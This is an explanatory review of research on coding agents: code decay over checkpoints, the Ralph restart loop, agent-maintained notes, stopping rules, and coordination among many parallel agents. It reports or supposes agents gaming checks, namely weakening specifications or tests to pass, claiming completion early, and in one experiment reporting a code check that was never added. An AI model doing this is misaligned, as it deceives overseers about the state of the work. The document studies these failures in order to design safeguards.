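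The code started out cleaner under both prompts but usually still got worse, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4, when given the list of bad habits, ended with cleaner code than it started with. The list may be hard to follow consistently, because it forbids very large functions but warns against "a ton of helper methods", and splitting a large function creates more helpers.

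### What causes the decay

One explanation is that agents read their own poor code and build on it. Another is that programs get messier as they gain features, whoever writes them. SlopCodeBench can't separate the two, because the agents always continue from their own code and nobody else implements the same specifications.

One useful control would be to start an agent on a later checkpoint with clean code that behaves the same as the code it had written. If erosion then grew more slowly, the agent's earlier code would be part of the cause. Another would be to have human programmers work through all the checkpoints, which would show how much erosion comes from the specifications.

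Two studies have used versions of the first control, though they measure whether the next task succeeds rather than how fast the code erodes. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each run with two models, made the second and third changes twice, once on the developers' earlier code and once on their own. On their own code, the agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks, and the share of tasks in which the earlier tests also passed fell from 33.6 to 19.6 per cent.

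Nearly all of this loss came from code that was already broken. In two thirds of cases, the agent's own code failed earlier tests before the next task began, and only 1.9 per cent of those cases ended with every test passing. The repair rate in the two-state model was therefore close to zero, as one would expect when nobody told the agents that anything was wrong. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and did not already solve the new task, agents succeeded in 57.0 per cent of cases on their own code and 54.3 per cent on the developers' code, a difference that could be due to chance.

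Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agents often did worse at follow-up tasks on agent-written code than on human-written code, even when the agent-written code passed the existing tests. They removed the bodies of some functions in real projects and had agents write new ones. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task on the human version and on the agents' version. Success rates were lower on the agents' version in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

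The complexity of the code at the start of the follow-up task did not explain which version succeeded. The human and agent versions differed most clearly in how they checked input and handled errors. For example, a human-written function might report an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently continues with an empty value. Existing tests can miss such a difference, which may then cause a later feature to fail. The tests for the follow-up tasks came from the original projects, so they may favour the developers' way of handling errors. Pan and colleagues reduced this problem by checking that every hidden test followed from the written instructions. They also used newer models, which may be another reason for the different results.

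Both studies suggest that broken or subtly changed behaviour harms later work more than complicated code does. The SlopCodeBench data also fit this. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and a weak one with its cost (0.17). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared cleaner and messier versions of the same code on 33 tasks. Cleaner code made no difference to whether agents finished, but agents left a smaller footprint when working on it.

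Bad structure could still matter more over longer sequences of changes. Pan's sequences had only three changes, with a median of 17 changed lines each in the developers' versions, and Patel's had two steps. A 240-line function may also be a bigger problem for a person who has to review it than for an agent.

### Clean-up runs

One remedy is to schedule runs that only clean up the code, for example every night or after every few features. No published experiment seems to have tested this over a long period, but each clean-up might not have to remove much. If every feature adds 0.026 to erosion, as in the agents' trajectories, and a clean-up after each feature removes a tenth of the total, erosion levels off at 0.26, below the human average of 0.34. At that level, each clean-up removes as much as each feature adds.

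How reliably agents refactor code depends on the instruction. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) compares two ways of asking an agent to refactor. When the prompt only asked it to improve maintainability, 41 to 57 per cent of its refactorings were variable renamings, and fewer than half of the runs improved a measure of code quality. When a tool listed specific problems and their locations, the agent made more structural changes, such as moving part of a long function into a new one. These changes used more tokens and were more likely to break the program.

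A scheduled run can also use a list of specific problems to decide when to stop. If the tool reports every function with a CC above 10, a run that finds none can leave the code alone, much as a Kubernetes controller makes no changes when the right number of Pods is running. An agent could still pass this check by splitting a function into pieces that are harder to follow than the original.

The greater danger is that a clean-up breaks something. Later agents cope fairly well with messy code but rarely repair failures they inherit, so a clean-up that lowers erosion but breaks one feature could leave the project worse off. The harness should therefore discard any clean-up that makes a test fail. If some tests already fail, a scheduled run would probably do more good by fixing those first.

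## One coding agent restarted on the same prompt

In SlopCodeBench, every run receives a new specification. Many developers instead write the specification once and keep restarting an agent on it until the program matches. The best-known way of doing this is the Ralph loop, which Geoffrey Huntley described in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* in July 2025. The name comes from a character in *The Simpsons*. In its simplest form, the loop is one line for a command shell:

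`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

This line gives the text in PROMPT.md to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and repeats this every time the agent finishes. Every run starts with an empty conversation, so the agent can learn about earlier runs only from the files and the version history. Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language called CURSED.

### One run of the loop

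Before starting the loop, Huntley discusses the requirements with the agent at length and has it write them into a folder of specification files. A file called fix_plan.md lists the unfinished work in order of priority, and AGENT.md explains how to build and run the project. Suppose the specifications describe a function that splits text at commas, which no run has written yet. The next run could go like this:

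1. The agent reads the specifications and fix_plan.md.
2. It picks the item it considers most important, here the missing function.
3. It searches the code in case the function already exists.
4. It writes the function and runs the tests for that part of the program.
5. If they pass, it updates fix_plan.md and saves the changes to the version history.
6. It stops, and the shell starts the next run.

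Huntley added the third step because the agent often searched badly, concluded that a feature was missing and wrote it a second time.

The main rule is one task per run. The model can take in only about 170,000 tokens, and Huntley finds that its work gets worse as this space fills up. Rereading the specifications in every run uses extra tokens but leaves most of the space free for the task. Huntley relaxes the rule in a later version of the prompt, asking for the ten most important things, but advises going back to one if the project starts to go wrong.

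Small tasks alone don't prevent cycles. In Wang-Lin's bug-fixing experiments, models that fixed one bug at a time cycled more than models that rewrote the whole file. But those models had no tests and no list of what earlier runs had done.

### The version built into Claude Code

In Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, an official plugin for Claude Code, a script called a stop hook blocks the agent when it tries to finish and sends it the same prompt again. The loop ends when the agent writes an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or after a maximum number of iterations.

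The harness checks only that the phrase matches exactly, not that the work is done. According to a copy of the plugin's manual on the code-hosting site GitCode, the number of iterations is unlimited unless the user sets a maximum. The plugin also recognises only one phrase, so the agent can't use a different one to end the loop and report that it is stuck. For these reasons, the manual recommends the iteration limit as the main safeguard.

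The plugin keeps the whole loop in one session, so the conversation grows. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, objects that this misses the point of the technique, which is to divide the work among separate contexts. The history-removal experiment gives this objection some support. Without the transcript, models copied their old drafts less often but were only slightly more successful.

### Whether the code converges toward the specification

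Huntley writes that the method requires a belief in "eventual consistency", a database term for copies that differ for a while but become identical once updates stop. Databases guarantee this with fixed rules for merging updates. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) also describes an expectation that the code will converge toward the specification over many iterations. However, the Ralph loop meets only some of the conditions under which a reconciliation loop settles.

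A coding agent restarted on the same prompt has a declared target in its specifications, but it can change them. The ReplicaSet controller, by contrast, doesn't change the number of Pods it has to reach. Huntley's prompt tells the agent to correct inconsistencies in the specifications and to write new ones for missing parts of the standard library. An agent that found a feature too difficult could in principle weaken the specification to match its code.

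The target can also contradict itself. One of Huntley's specifications defined the same keyword twice, for opposing purposes. Huntley noticed only a month into the project, and the mistake wasted a lot of time. More runs could not have satisfied both definitions, as with the self-driving car that had no permissible speed.

The loop avoids ownership conflicts between runs because only one run works on the project at a time, but conflicts can still arise when people edit the same code. Dex once left a loop running for six hours to bring a messy codebase into line with a document of coding standards. Reviewers mostly liked the result, but it soon conflicted with other changes, and the team never merged it. The team now starts such a loop only once a night, which produces one small change that people can review and merge in the morning.

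The agent relies heavily on the model's judgement to measure the remaining difference. A controller counts Pods, but this agent has to search the code and compare it with pages of prose. Tests make part of the comparison exact, but the agent writes many of them itself and may decide that a failing test is no longer relevant. The program could therefore pass every test and still not meet the specification.

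The loop also doesn't ensure that each run reduces the difference. The prompt tells the agent to save its changes after the tests pass, but nothing outside the agent enforces this. Huntley warns that users will sometimes wake up to code that doesn't compile and that the loop can't repair. They then have to return to an earlier version or write new prompts to fix the current one. A harness that ran the full test suite itself and rejected failing changes would prevent many of these failures.

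The shell restarts the agent whether or not any work remains, with a prompt that tells it to implement what is missing. Dex recalls Huntley using the word "overbaking" for what happens when a loop runs too long. In one example, a project acquired support for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

Huntley makes up for these gaps by watching the agent's output and adding an instruction when a mistake keeps recurring. In the terms used earlier, F changes during the project, and Huntley is part of F. CURSED is therefore evidence of what the loop can do with an experienced engineer in charge. Even then, Huntley expects the loop to complete only about 90 per cent of a new project and would not use it on existing code.

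*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with less favorable results, collects 112 large programming tasks from open-source projects, university courses and research code. Each task has many interdependent pieces with their own tests. The tests for a finished piece keep running, so they detect when later work breaks it.

Claude Opus 4.7 completed 19 tasks in one stretch, and 28 when an outer loop sent it back to the unfinished pieces. The share of tests passed rose from 41 to 53 per cent. The agent had evidently stopped too early in many cases, but three quarters of the tasks remained incomplete even with the outer loop. Li and colleagues explain that attempting every piece is not enough, because the later pieces inherit problems from earlier ones.

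They also compared four ways of continuing. The two "goal modes" keep a session working toward a stated goal, and "dynamic workflows" give parts of the work to temporary agents.

| Method | Contexts used per run | Tasks completed | Regressions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph loop | 13 | 7.8% | 0.17 |
| Claude Code goal mode | 35 | 17.7% | 0.13 |
| Codex goal mode | 33 | 20.6% | 0.34 |
| Claude Code dynamic workflows | 98 | 24.1% | 0.36 |

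The Ralph loop completed the fewest tasks, but it also used the fewest contexts, so it may simply have done less work. It may also have caused few regressions because it had fewer finished pieces to break. The first three completion rates are impossible with exactly 112 tasks, so the methods apparently did not all attempt the same set. The table shows how these configurations performed, but it is weak evidence about which method is best.

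### Notes that one run leaves for the next

The Ralph loop depends on its notes, because a fresh run has no other record of why an earlier run did something. Huntley has the agent explain in each test's documentation why the test matters, so that a later run doesn't delete the test. But if a model maintains the notes, they can deteriorate like any other text it edits repeatedly.

An agent that rewrites its own advice can lose most of it in a single step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that operated simulated everyday apps and rewrote its whole collection of advice after each task. After 60 steps, the advice was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. The next rewrite cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model achieved with no advice.

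This is a single case, but it shows how one bad rewrite can destroy the work of 60 steps. The same paper's remedy, ACE, stores the notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. The model proposes new entries, and ordinary code adds them and removes near-duplicates. A careless update can still add a bad entry, but it can't shorten the whole file to a paragraph.

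Notes can also get worse gradually. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that turn their experience into general lessons and keep revising them. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without notes. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions together, but when it revised the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds.

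Choosing puzzles the model had already solved could exaggerate such a fall, because some of those successes may have been lucky. A larger test that accounts for this used 33 puzzles, with ten repetitions. Average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without notes, 55.1 per cent after one round of revisions and 38.5 per cent after ten rounds.

Accuracy also declined with newer models that could freely edit and delete their notes. A coding agent based on GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without notes and peaked at 80 with them, then fell to 68 by step 400. With Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy rose from 40 per cent without notes to 58, then fell to 48, which was still higher than without notes.

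To find out which part of the updating did the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same experience in the same order but restricted what it could do:

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes, but can't reword them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
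| Keeps the original records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewording notes did harm, and so did seeing earlier notes, which could carry a mistaken lesson into new ones. But deleting notes helped, so keeping every note isn't the solution. ACE's separate entries didn't solve the problem completely. A wider comparison included ACE and six other published methods, and all seven declined from their peak in at least one setting.

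Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, gives advice that seems to contradict this. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) recommends that long-running agents frequently rewrite their scratchpad file instead of adding to it, to avoid drift. Lin does not measure the effect of this rule separately.

The two positions may be compatible, because the notes serve different purposes. A scratchpad records the current state of the work, so a note like "the parser is broken" becomes false once the parser is fixed. If the file only grows, later runs would still see the parser listed as broken. If a rewrite of the scratchpad leaves something out, the agent can often recover it from the code. But a lesson such as "this library fails on empty files" may have no other source once the original conversation is gone.

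The source material for a rewrite also matters. Huntley often deletes fix_plan.md and starts a run that compares the code with the specifications and writes a new list. The new list therefore comes from the original sources rather than from a summary of a summary. This method resembles the experiment in which GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the solutions together and lost nothing, but it would still lose a note about a failed approach that left no trace in the code.

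Another safeguard is to test a note before keeping it. In *AgentBrew* (2026), an agent that fails a maths problem tries again with a provisional note. If the retry succeeds, a curator decides whether to save the note. On one set of problems, 62 per cent of failures led to a saved note with this method, compared with 27 per cent when the curator judged untested notes. The agent also did better on later test problems. However, a retry can succeed by luck, so one success doesn't prove that the note was useful.

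It is unclear how many projects keep such notes. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, searched 36,487 public code repositories and confirmed that agents ran in automated loops in 217 of them, mostly to review proposed changes. They found none of the state files that practitioners recommend, although their search could not detect files kept only on a developer's own computer. The articles and posts they reviewed contained no systematic evidence that these loops have the benefits people claim.

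### Loops that do not stop

Huntley's loop deliberately has no limit and relies on a person to end it, but other programs lack an effective limit by mistake. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,549 projects that use LLM agents. The researchers wrote a tool that reads a project's code without running it and looks for loops that can keep calling a model or another costly operation with no firm limit. The tool reported 74 loops, and the researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

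LiteRAG, a software project, asks a model for a plan and repeats the request as long as the plan comes back too badly formatted to read. An NVIDIA assistant has a similar loop for empty answers. Each retry adds the sentence "Respond with a real output" to the conversation, so each call costs more than the last.

Both loops have an exit, but it depends on what the model writes, so Hou and colleagues don't count it as a limit. A numerical limit can also be in the wrong place. For example, if an agent may take at most 20 turns per call but the surrounding program can call it any number of times, the total number of turns is still unlimited.

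The affected projects make up 0.7 per cent of the sample, but this doesn't measure how often agents get stuck. Hou and colleagues found code that could run for ever and did not observe it doing so. Their tool also ignores loops that make no progress before reaching a limit, including most of the cycles described so far.

Steve Yegge, who developed Gas Town, a system for coordinating coding agents, says it worked very well up to Claude Opus 4.6 (quoted in Willison, 2026). With Opus 4.7, he says, there were always "just two more things" to adjust in Gas Town itself, and the model never got to real work with it. This is one user's report without measurements, and Yegge adds that Gas Town had other problems too.

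The same model has also stopped too soon. In LoopsBench, Opus 4.7 completed nine more tasks when an outer loop sent it back to work. *RHO* (2026) let coding agents take as many turns as they wanted to write programs for seven simulated robot tasks, but they submitted early, and Opus 4.7 scored only 16 per cent. So the tendency to continue or stop isn't a fixed property of the model. Gas Town may have been especially prone to endless adjustment because Yegge used it only to build itself, so there was no outside task for judging when it was good enough.

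### Comparing stopping rules

A harness can take the decision away from the agent that does the work. Four common rules fail in different ways:

| Stop when | May stop too early if | May never stop if |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | The tests miss a requirement | A test is wrong or the requirements conflict |
| A run changes nothing | The run overlooks remaining work | Every run finds something to add or reword |
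| The budget runs out | The task needs more time or money | (It always stops) |
| A separate judge approves | The judge believes a false claim | The judge always asks for more |

Tests are the clearest check when they cover the requirements. The harness should run them itself, on a copy that the agent can't edit. Otherwise the agent can pass by weakening a test.

**No change** is easy to check, but a single run may change nothing by chance. If a run on an unfinished project has a 20 per cent chance of finding nothing to do, requiring three such runs in a row lowers the chance of stopping at that point to 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. The stricter rule takes more runs to stop once the project is finished. If each run then has an even chance of making a needless edit, it takes 14 runs on average to get three in a row without one. The harness also has to ignore the notes when checking for changes,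 because the agent may update them in every run.

**A separate judge** can assess requirements that have no test. Claude Code's /goal command uses one, according to Anthropic's documentation. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's condition is met, not yet met or impossible to meet. A verdict of impossible could end a loop whose requirements contradict each other, which the plugin's single phrase can't do. But this judge can't run commands or open files, so if the agent writes that all tests pass without having run them, the judge can catch the mistake only from the transcript.

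Asking a judge repeatedly also makes a false approval more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts unfinished work 5 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 20 turns is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. The harness can reduce this risk by asking the judge only after the tests pass.

Cursor removed its judge because the agents seemed good enough at finishing their work. In the next version, the main agent sometimes claimed too early that it was finished. Lin blames this on giving one agent too many roles, including deciding whether the work was done.

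**A budget** is the only one of the four rules that guarantees the loop will end, so every unattended loop needs one, even if it also uses another rule. A budget doesn't ensure a good result, and a loop that reaches its limit may leave the project half changed. The plugin's manual suggests planning for this in the prompt. For example, the prompt could tell an agent that hasn't finished after 15 iterations to write down what is blocking it, what it has tried and what else might work, so that a person can take over.

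## Many agents building one codebase

The Ralph loop runs one agent at a time, but it is already common for runs to overlap, as with the two agents editing one README. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 33,596 changes that coding agents proposed to open-source projects. For 79 per cent of them, another agent's proposal was open at the same time.

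In early 2026, 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a C compiler, and hundreds of agents at Cursor built a web browser.

### A compiler written by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They wrote it in the language Rust, with the aim of compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran in an endless loop like Huntley's, with its own copy of the code. No agent led the others, and they could not send each other messages.

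The agents claimed tasks through lock files in a shared repository:

1. An agent picks a task and writes a small text file named after it, such as parse_if_statement.txt, in a folder called current_tasks.
2. It uploads this file to the shared repository. If another agent has already claimed the task, the version-control system Git forces the second agent to choose a different one.
3. The agent does the work in its own copy.
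4. It downloads the other agents' changes, merges them with its own and uploads the result.
5. It deletes the lock file, and the loop starts a new session.

Git rejects a push based on an outdated copy, just as Kubernetes rejects an update with an outdated version number. Agents claim a task before starting work on it, so if another agent claims it first, the slower one has only wasted the effort of writing a short text file.

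This worked well while many tests were failing for different reasons, because each agent could take a different test. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of its tests, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. Two agents often changed the same lines, causing merge conflicts, but Carlini found that the agents could resolve them.

After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those from GCC, an established C compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. The new compiler also relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on x86 processors.

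### One bug for every agent

The agents got stuck when they first tried to compile the Linux kernel. The test suites had given them hundreds of separate results, but the kernel was one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the other agents' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. A lock on the task would have stopped the overwriting but left 15 agents idle.

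Carlini solved this by using GCC as a trusted reference. The new test worked as follows:

1. A script compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the files compiled by the agents' compiler are not the problem.
3. If it fails, the script recompiles some of those files with GCC to narrow down which ones cause the failure.
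4. The agent fixes the bug that those files reveal, while other agents work on bugs in other files.

To see why this helps, suppose that ten of the kernel's files each reveal a different bug, and that each agent's compiler handles a random tenth of the files. Each agent then gets one of these bugs on average. Two agents have a 1 per cent chance of both getting any given bug, so the chance that they share at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. When every agent compiled the whole kernel, they all had the same bugs. An agent with one faulty file among 300 can also find it in at most nine builds, by compiling half of the remaining suspects with GCC each time.

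Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Halving the set of files can miss such a pair, because each half works if the two files end up in different halves. So the agents also needed delta debugging, a method that shrinks a failing set of files to a small combination that still fails.

Carlini used a similar idea to save time on the ordinary tests, with a fast option that ran only 1 or 10 per cent of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken something. The samples varied between agents, so together they covered far more of the tests. The GCC method is harder to copy, because it needs a trusted program that can replace the new one file by file. A team without one would have to find another way to split up a single large failure.

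### Locks and version checks at Cursor

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor built a browser called FastRender. A single agent had made some progress but kept losing track of the work. The first multi-agent design gave all agents equal status and a shared file, where each could see what the others were doing and claim a task. An agent had to lock the file before changing it.

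The agents held locks for too long, forgot to release them, failed while holding them or changed the file without locking it. By Lin's later estimate, twenty agents slowed to the speed of one to three, and they spent most of their time waiting. Only one agent can hold a lock at a time, so if each agent needs the lock for a share h of its work, at most 1/h agents can be productive at once. A speed of one to three agents therefore suggests that they held the lock for at least a third of their work.

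The compiler project avoided this by having a separate lock for each task, so an agent that forgot to release a lock blocked only that task, not the whole team. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, also found that separate claims help. When agents claimed their tasks in a shared log, the share of work that duplicated another agent's task fell from 78 per cent to zero, and useful output more than tripled.

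It also matters whether the agents or the harness manage the locks. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) used a program to enforce the locks in tests with GPT-4o, and this eliminated the type of conflict under study. But the program silently dropped every conflicting operation, so the absence of conflicts didn't mean all the work got done.

Lin then replaced the locks with optimistic concurrency control, the kind of version check that Kubernetes uses. This was simpler and more reliable, but the project still made little progress. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin attributes this to the fact that no agent was responsible for the hard problems.

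Version checks can also waste time when agents use them for the code itself. A Kubernetes controller can redo a rejected write almost instantly, while an agent may have to repeat many minutes of work. If 20 agents start from the same version of a file, and each round one write succeeds and the remaining agents start again, the 20 changes take 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 attempts. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system that avoids both waiting and starting over by having an agent repair only the part of its work that the conflict affects.

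### Planners and isolated workers

In Lin's third design, agents had separate roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor handed it to workers, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. This resolved many of the coordination problems, but each cycle lasted until its slowest worker finished, and a plan made in advance could not adapt to new discoveries. Lin then merged the planner and executor into one agent that ran continuously. Because it had too many roles, it sometimes stopped handing out work or did the work itself.

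The final design is a tree of agents. A root planner is responsible for the whole browser and writes no code. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Workers carry out single tasks in their own copies of the code and don't communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a report on what it did, what it found and any concerns. The planner uses these reports to decide what to do next.

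Lin had also added an integrator, an agent that checked and combined everyone's changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour and ran for a week without intervention. Lin said in an interview (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, with about 300 on each machine. Most commits had no merge conflicts, which Lin credits to how the planners divided the work. Conflicts were frequent in the compiler project, where agents chose their own tasks. Planning is a plausible reason for the difference, though the two projects also differ in many other ways.

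*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) supports this with a small scripted test in which up to 32 agents rewrote the same file. Warning them about conflicts was no better than doing nothing, because the warning always arrived after the edit. A planner that never scheduled overlapping edits at the same time prevented every conflict. The test doesn't show how well a planner can predict which files a real task will affect.

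### Requiring correct code before every commit

At one stage, Cursor's system required the code to be completely correct before every commit. Lin reports that a single typo or changed function could then halt the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix the error, and many overwrote each other's attempts. As with the Linux kernel, a check on the whole project gave every agent the same failure to fix.

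The rule would have been hard to keep even without this thrashing. At 1,000 commits an hour, a new one arrives every 3.6 seconds. If a full build and test takes ten minutes, testing commits one at a time covers only six an hour.

Lin therefore let agents commit code with small errors and rely on others to fix them soon. According to Lin, the error rate stayed small and constant. This can happen because the average number of errors in the code is the rate at which agents introduce them multiplied by how long each one lasts. For example, if agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 2 per cent of them introduce an error, and each error lasts 15 minutes, the code contains an average of 20 × 0.25 = 5 errors. That average stays the same as long as the agents keep fixing errors equally fast.

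The number of errors can stay steady for a week while the code hardly ever compiles. If the errors in this example arise independently, the chance that there are none at a given moment is e^−5, or less than 1 per cent.

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) tried to build the published browser and got 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. These results are consistent with a steady error rate, but also with agents that rarely tried to build the whole program. Lin published no error counts that would settle the question. A week later, Lin showed Willison a version that could load Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly and with JavaScript switched off.

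Lin acknowledges that a release needs something stricter. An agent would regularly take a snapshot of the code, fix the remaining errors and save the result to a separate "green" branch. The version that embedding-shapes tested had evidently not gone through this step.

Lin also describes a later run that recovered from a much worse state. The agents split the browser's code into many self-contained packages, which left it badly broken, but within a few days it was approaching working code again. In *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026), agents also built a C compiler. One of them accidentally committed a generated file of 74,107 lines, and the agent supervising it removed the file only three seconds later.

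### Stricter tests for the compiler

Carlini's project seems to support the opposite conclusion. Near its end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini made the rules stricter. An automatic test system checked new commits to keep them from breaking existing code.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because they involve different kinds of errors. The Rust compiler reports the location of a typo that stops the browser from compiling. A C compiler that mistranslates a rare expression may run without any warning until a test exposes the error. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents rarely repaired inherited failures that nobody had told them about. If silent errors last indefinitely, they accumulate, and the calculation above no longer gives a steady number.

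A rule that everything must work blocks every agent as soon as one of them makes a mistake. Carlini's rule, that existing functions must not stop working, can be enforced so that it blocks only the agent whose change breaks one. But this requires shared code that compiles, because otherwise the agents can't run the tests to find out whose change broke what.

The projects also differed in speed. The compiler project averaged about six sessions an hour over its two weeks, so its agents had far more time for tests than Cursor's agents had at their peak. A large project could combine the approaches by testing each worker's part before a commit and the whole program at regular intervals.

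Stricter tests didn't remove the problem completely. When Carlini tried to fix the compiler's remaining weaknesses, new features and bug fixes still frequently broke code that had worked. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines written entirely by agents. Few checks could block a change, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but automatic rules strictly limited which parts of the code could depend on which others. Engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, and later gave this work to agents that ran regularly.

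Lopopolo says the OpenAI team kept its checks loose because the agents produced more than people had time to review. Collisions between hundreds of agents can't be the reason, since the team merged about 1,500 sets of changes in five months, or roughly ten a day. The post includes a warning that the same policy would be irresponsible in a slower project.

All three accounts come from people who built the systems and work for companies that sell coding agents. None of the projects had a control, such as a single agent with the same budget. Lin also switched models and rewrote the instructions while changing the design, so it is unclear how much the final tree of planners contributed.

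### Two agents with overlapping tasks

Controlled experiments are much smaller, but they can isolate the drawbacks of working in parallel. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two new features that are compatible but usually affect the same code. Two agents are each given one feature, work in separate copies of the code, and can message each other. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

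Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four.

Some of that decline would happen even without coordination problems, because every extra feature is another chance to fail. If agents succeeded independently and at the same rate, the two-agent success rate of 68.6 per cent would imply 83 per cent for each agent, which predicts 57 per cent for three agents and 47 per cent for four. The actual results were clearly worse, which suggests that coordination gets harder as the team grows.

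Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps sending messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. They could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use. In another, an agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain the check. The other agent couldn't verify the claim because it couldn't see its partner's copy.

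*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and also let agents take turns. Some of its tasks require both agents to change the same code. For example, one user may want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants an option for descending order. In other tasks, the agents write separate parts that have to fit together. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both users. Costs are for the tasks with overlapping edits and are relative to one agent given both requests.

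| Set-up | Same code | Parts that must fit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, with agreed checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |

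Having the agents work one after the other recovered most of the loss at almost no extra cost, because the second agent could see the first agent's finished code. Six combinations of other models and harnesses showed the same pattern. But taking turns becomes very slow with hundreds of agents.

Even when parallel agents could run the hidden tests for their own requests, they satisfied both users in only 38 per cent of the tasks with overlapping edits, while a single agent with all the tests reached 98 per cent. Each agent's change could be correct by itself and still not work with the other agent's change.

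Giving each of the two agents a second turn didn't help. Success on overlapping edits was 50 per cent instead of 54, and the cost rose to 1.88. Agents thrashed more when they were given the history of earlier edits. They overwrote their predecessor's work in 30 per cent of hand-offs, up from 15, and restored their own overwritten code in 39 per cent of runs, also up from 15. They tended to see the other agent's edits as failed attempts at their own task, whereas without the history they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it.

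### Automatic merging

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) could merge conflicting edits automatically. It guarantees that all copies become identical once they have received the same edits, in any order. In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) had up to five agents write small web applications in one shared CRDT document. To claim a task, an agent writes its name beside it, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, the agent starts the task. A claim expires after two minutes, so a crashed agent can't block a task indefinitely.

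Agents may not wait long enough before checking whether they have won a task. Pugachev proves that only one agent can win, but the proof assumes that all copies match before the agents check. Updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to arrive, and 5 per cent took more than 200, so two agents could occasionally both pass the check.

In all 600 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the copies became identical. Agents working in parallel finished a noughts-and-crosses game 21 per cent faster than when working in sequence, but they were 39 per cent slower to finish a program that animates algorithms. Their version of that program was nearly three times as long as the sequential one, so the delay came at least partly from writing more code.

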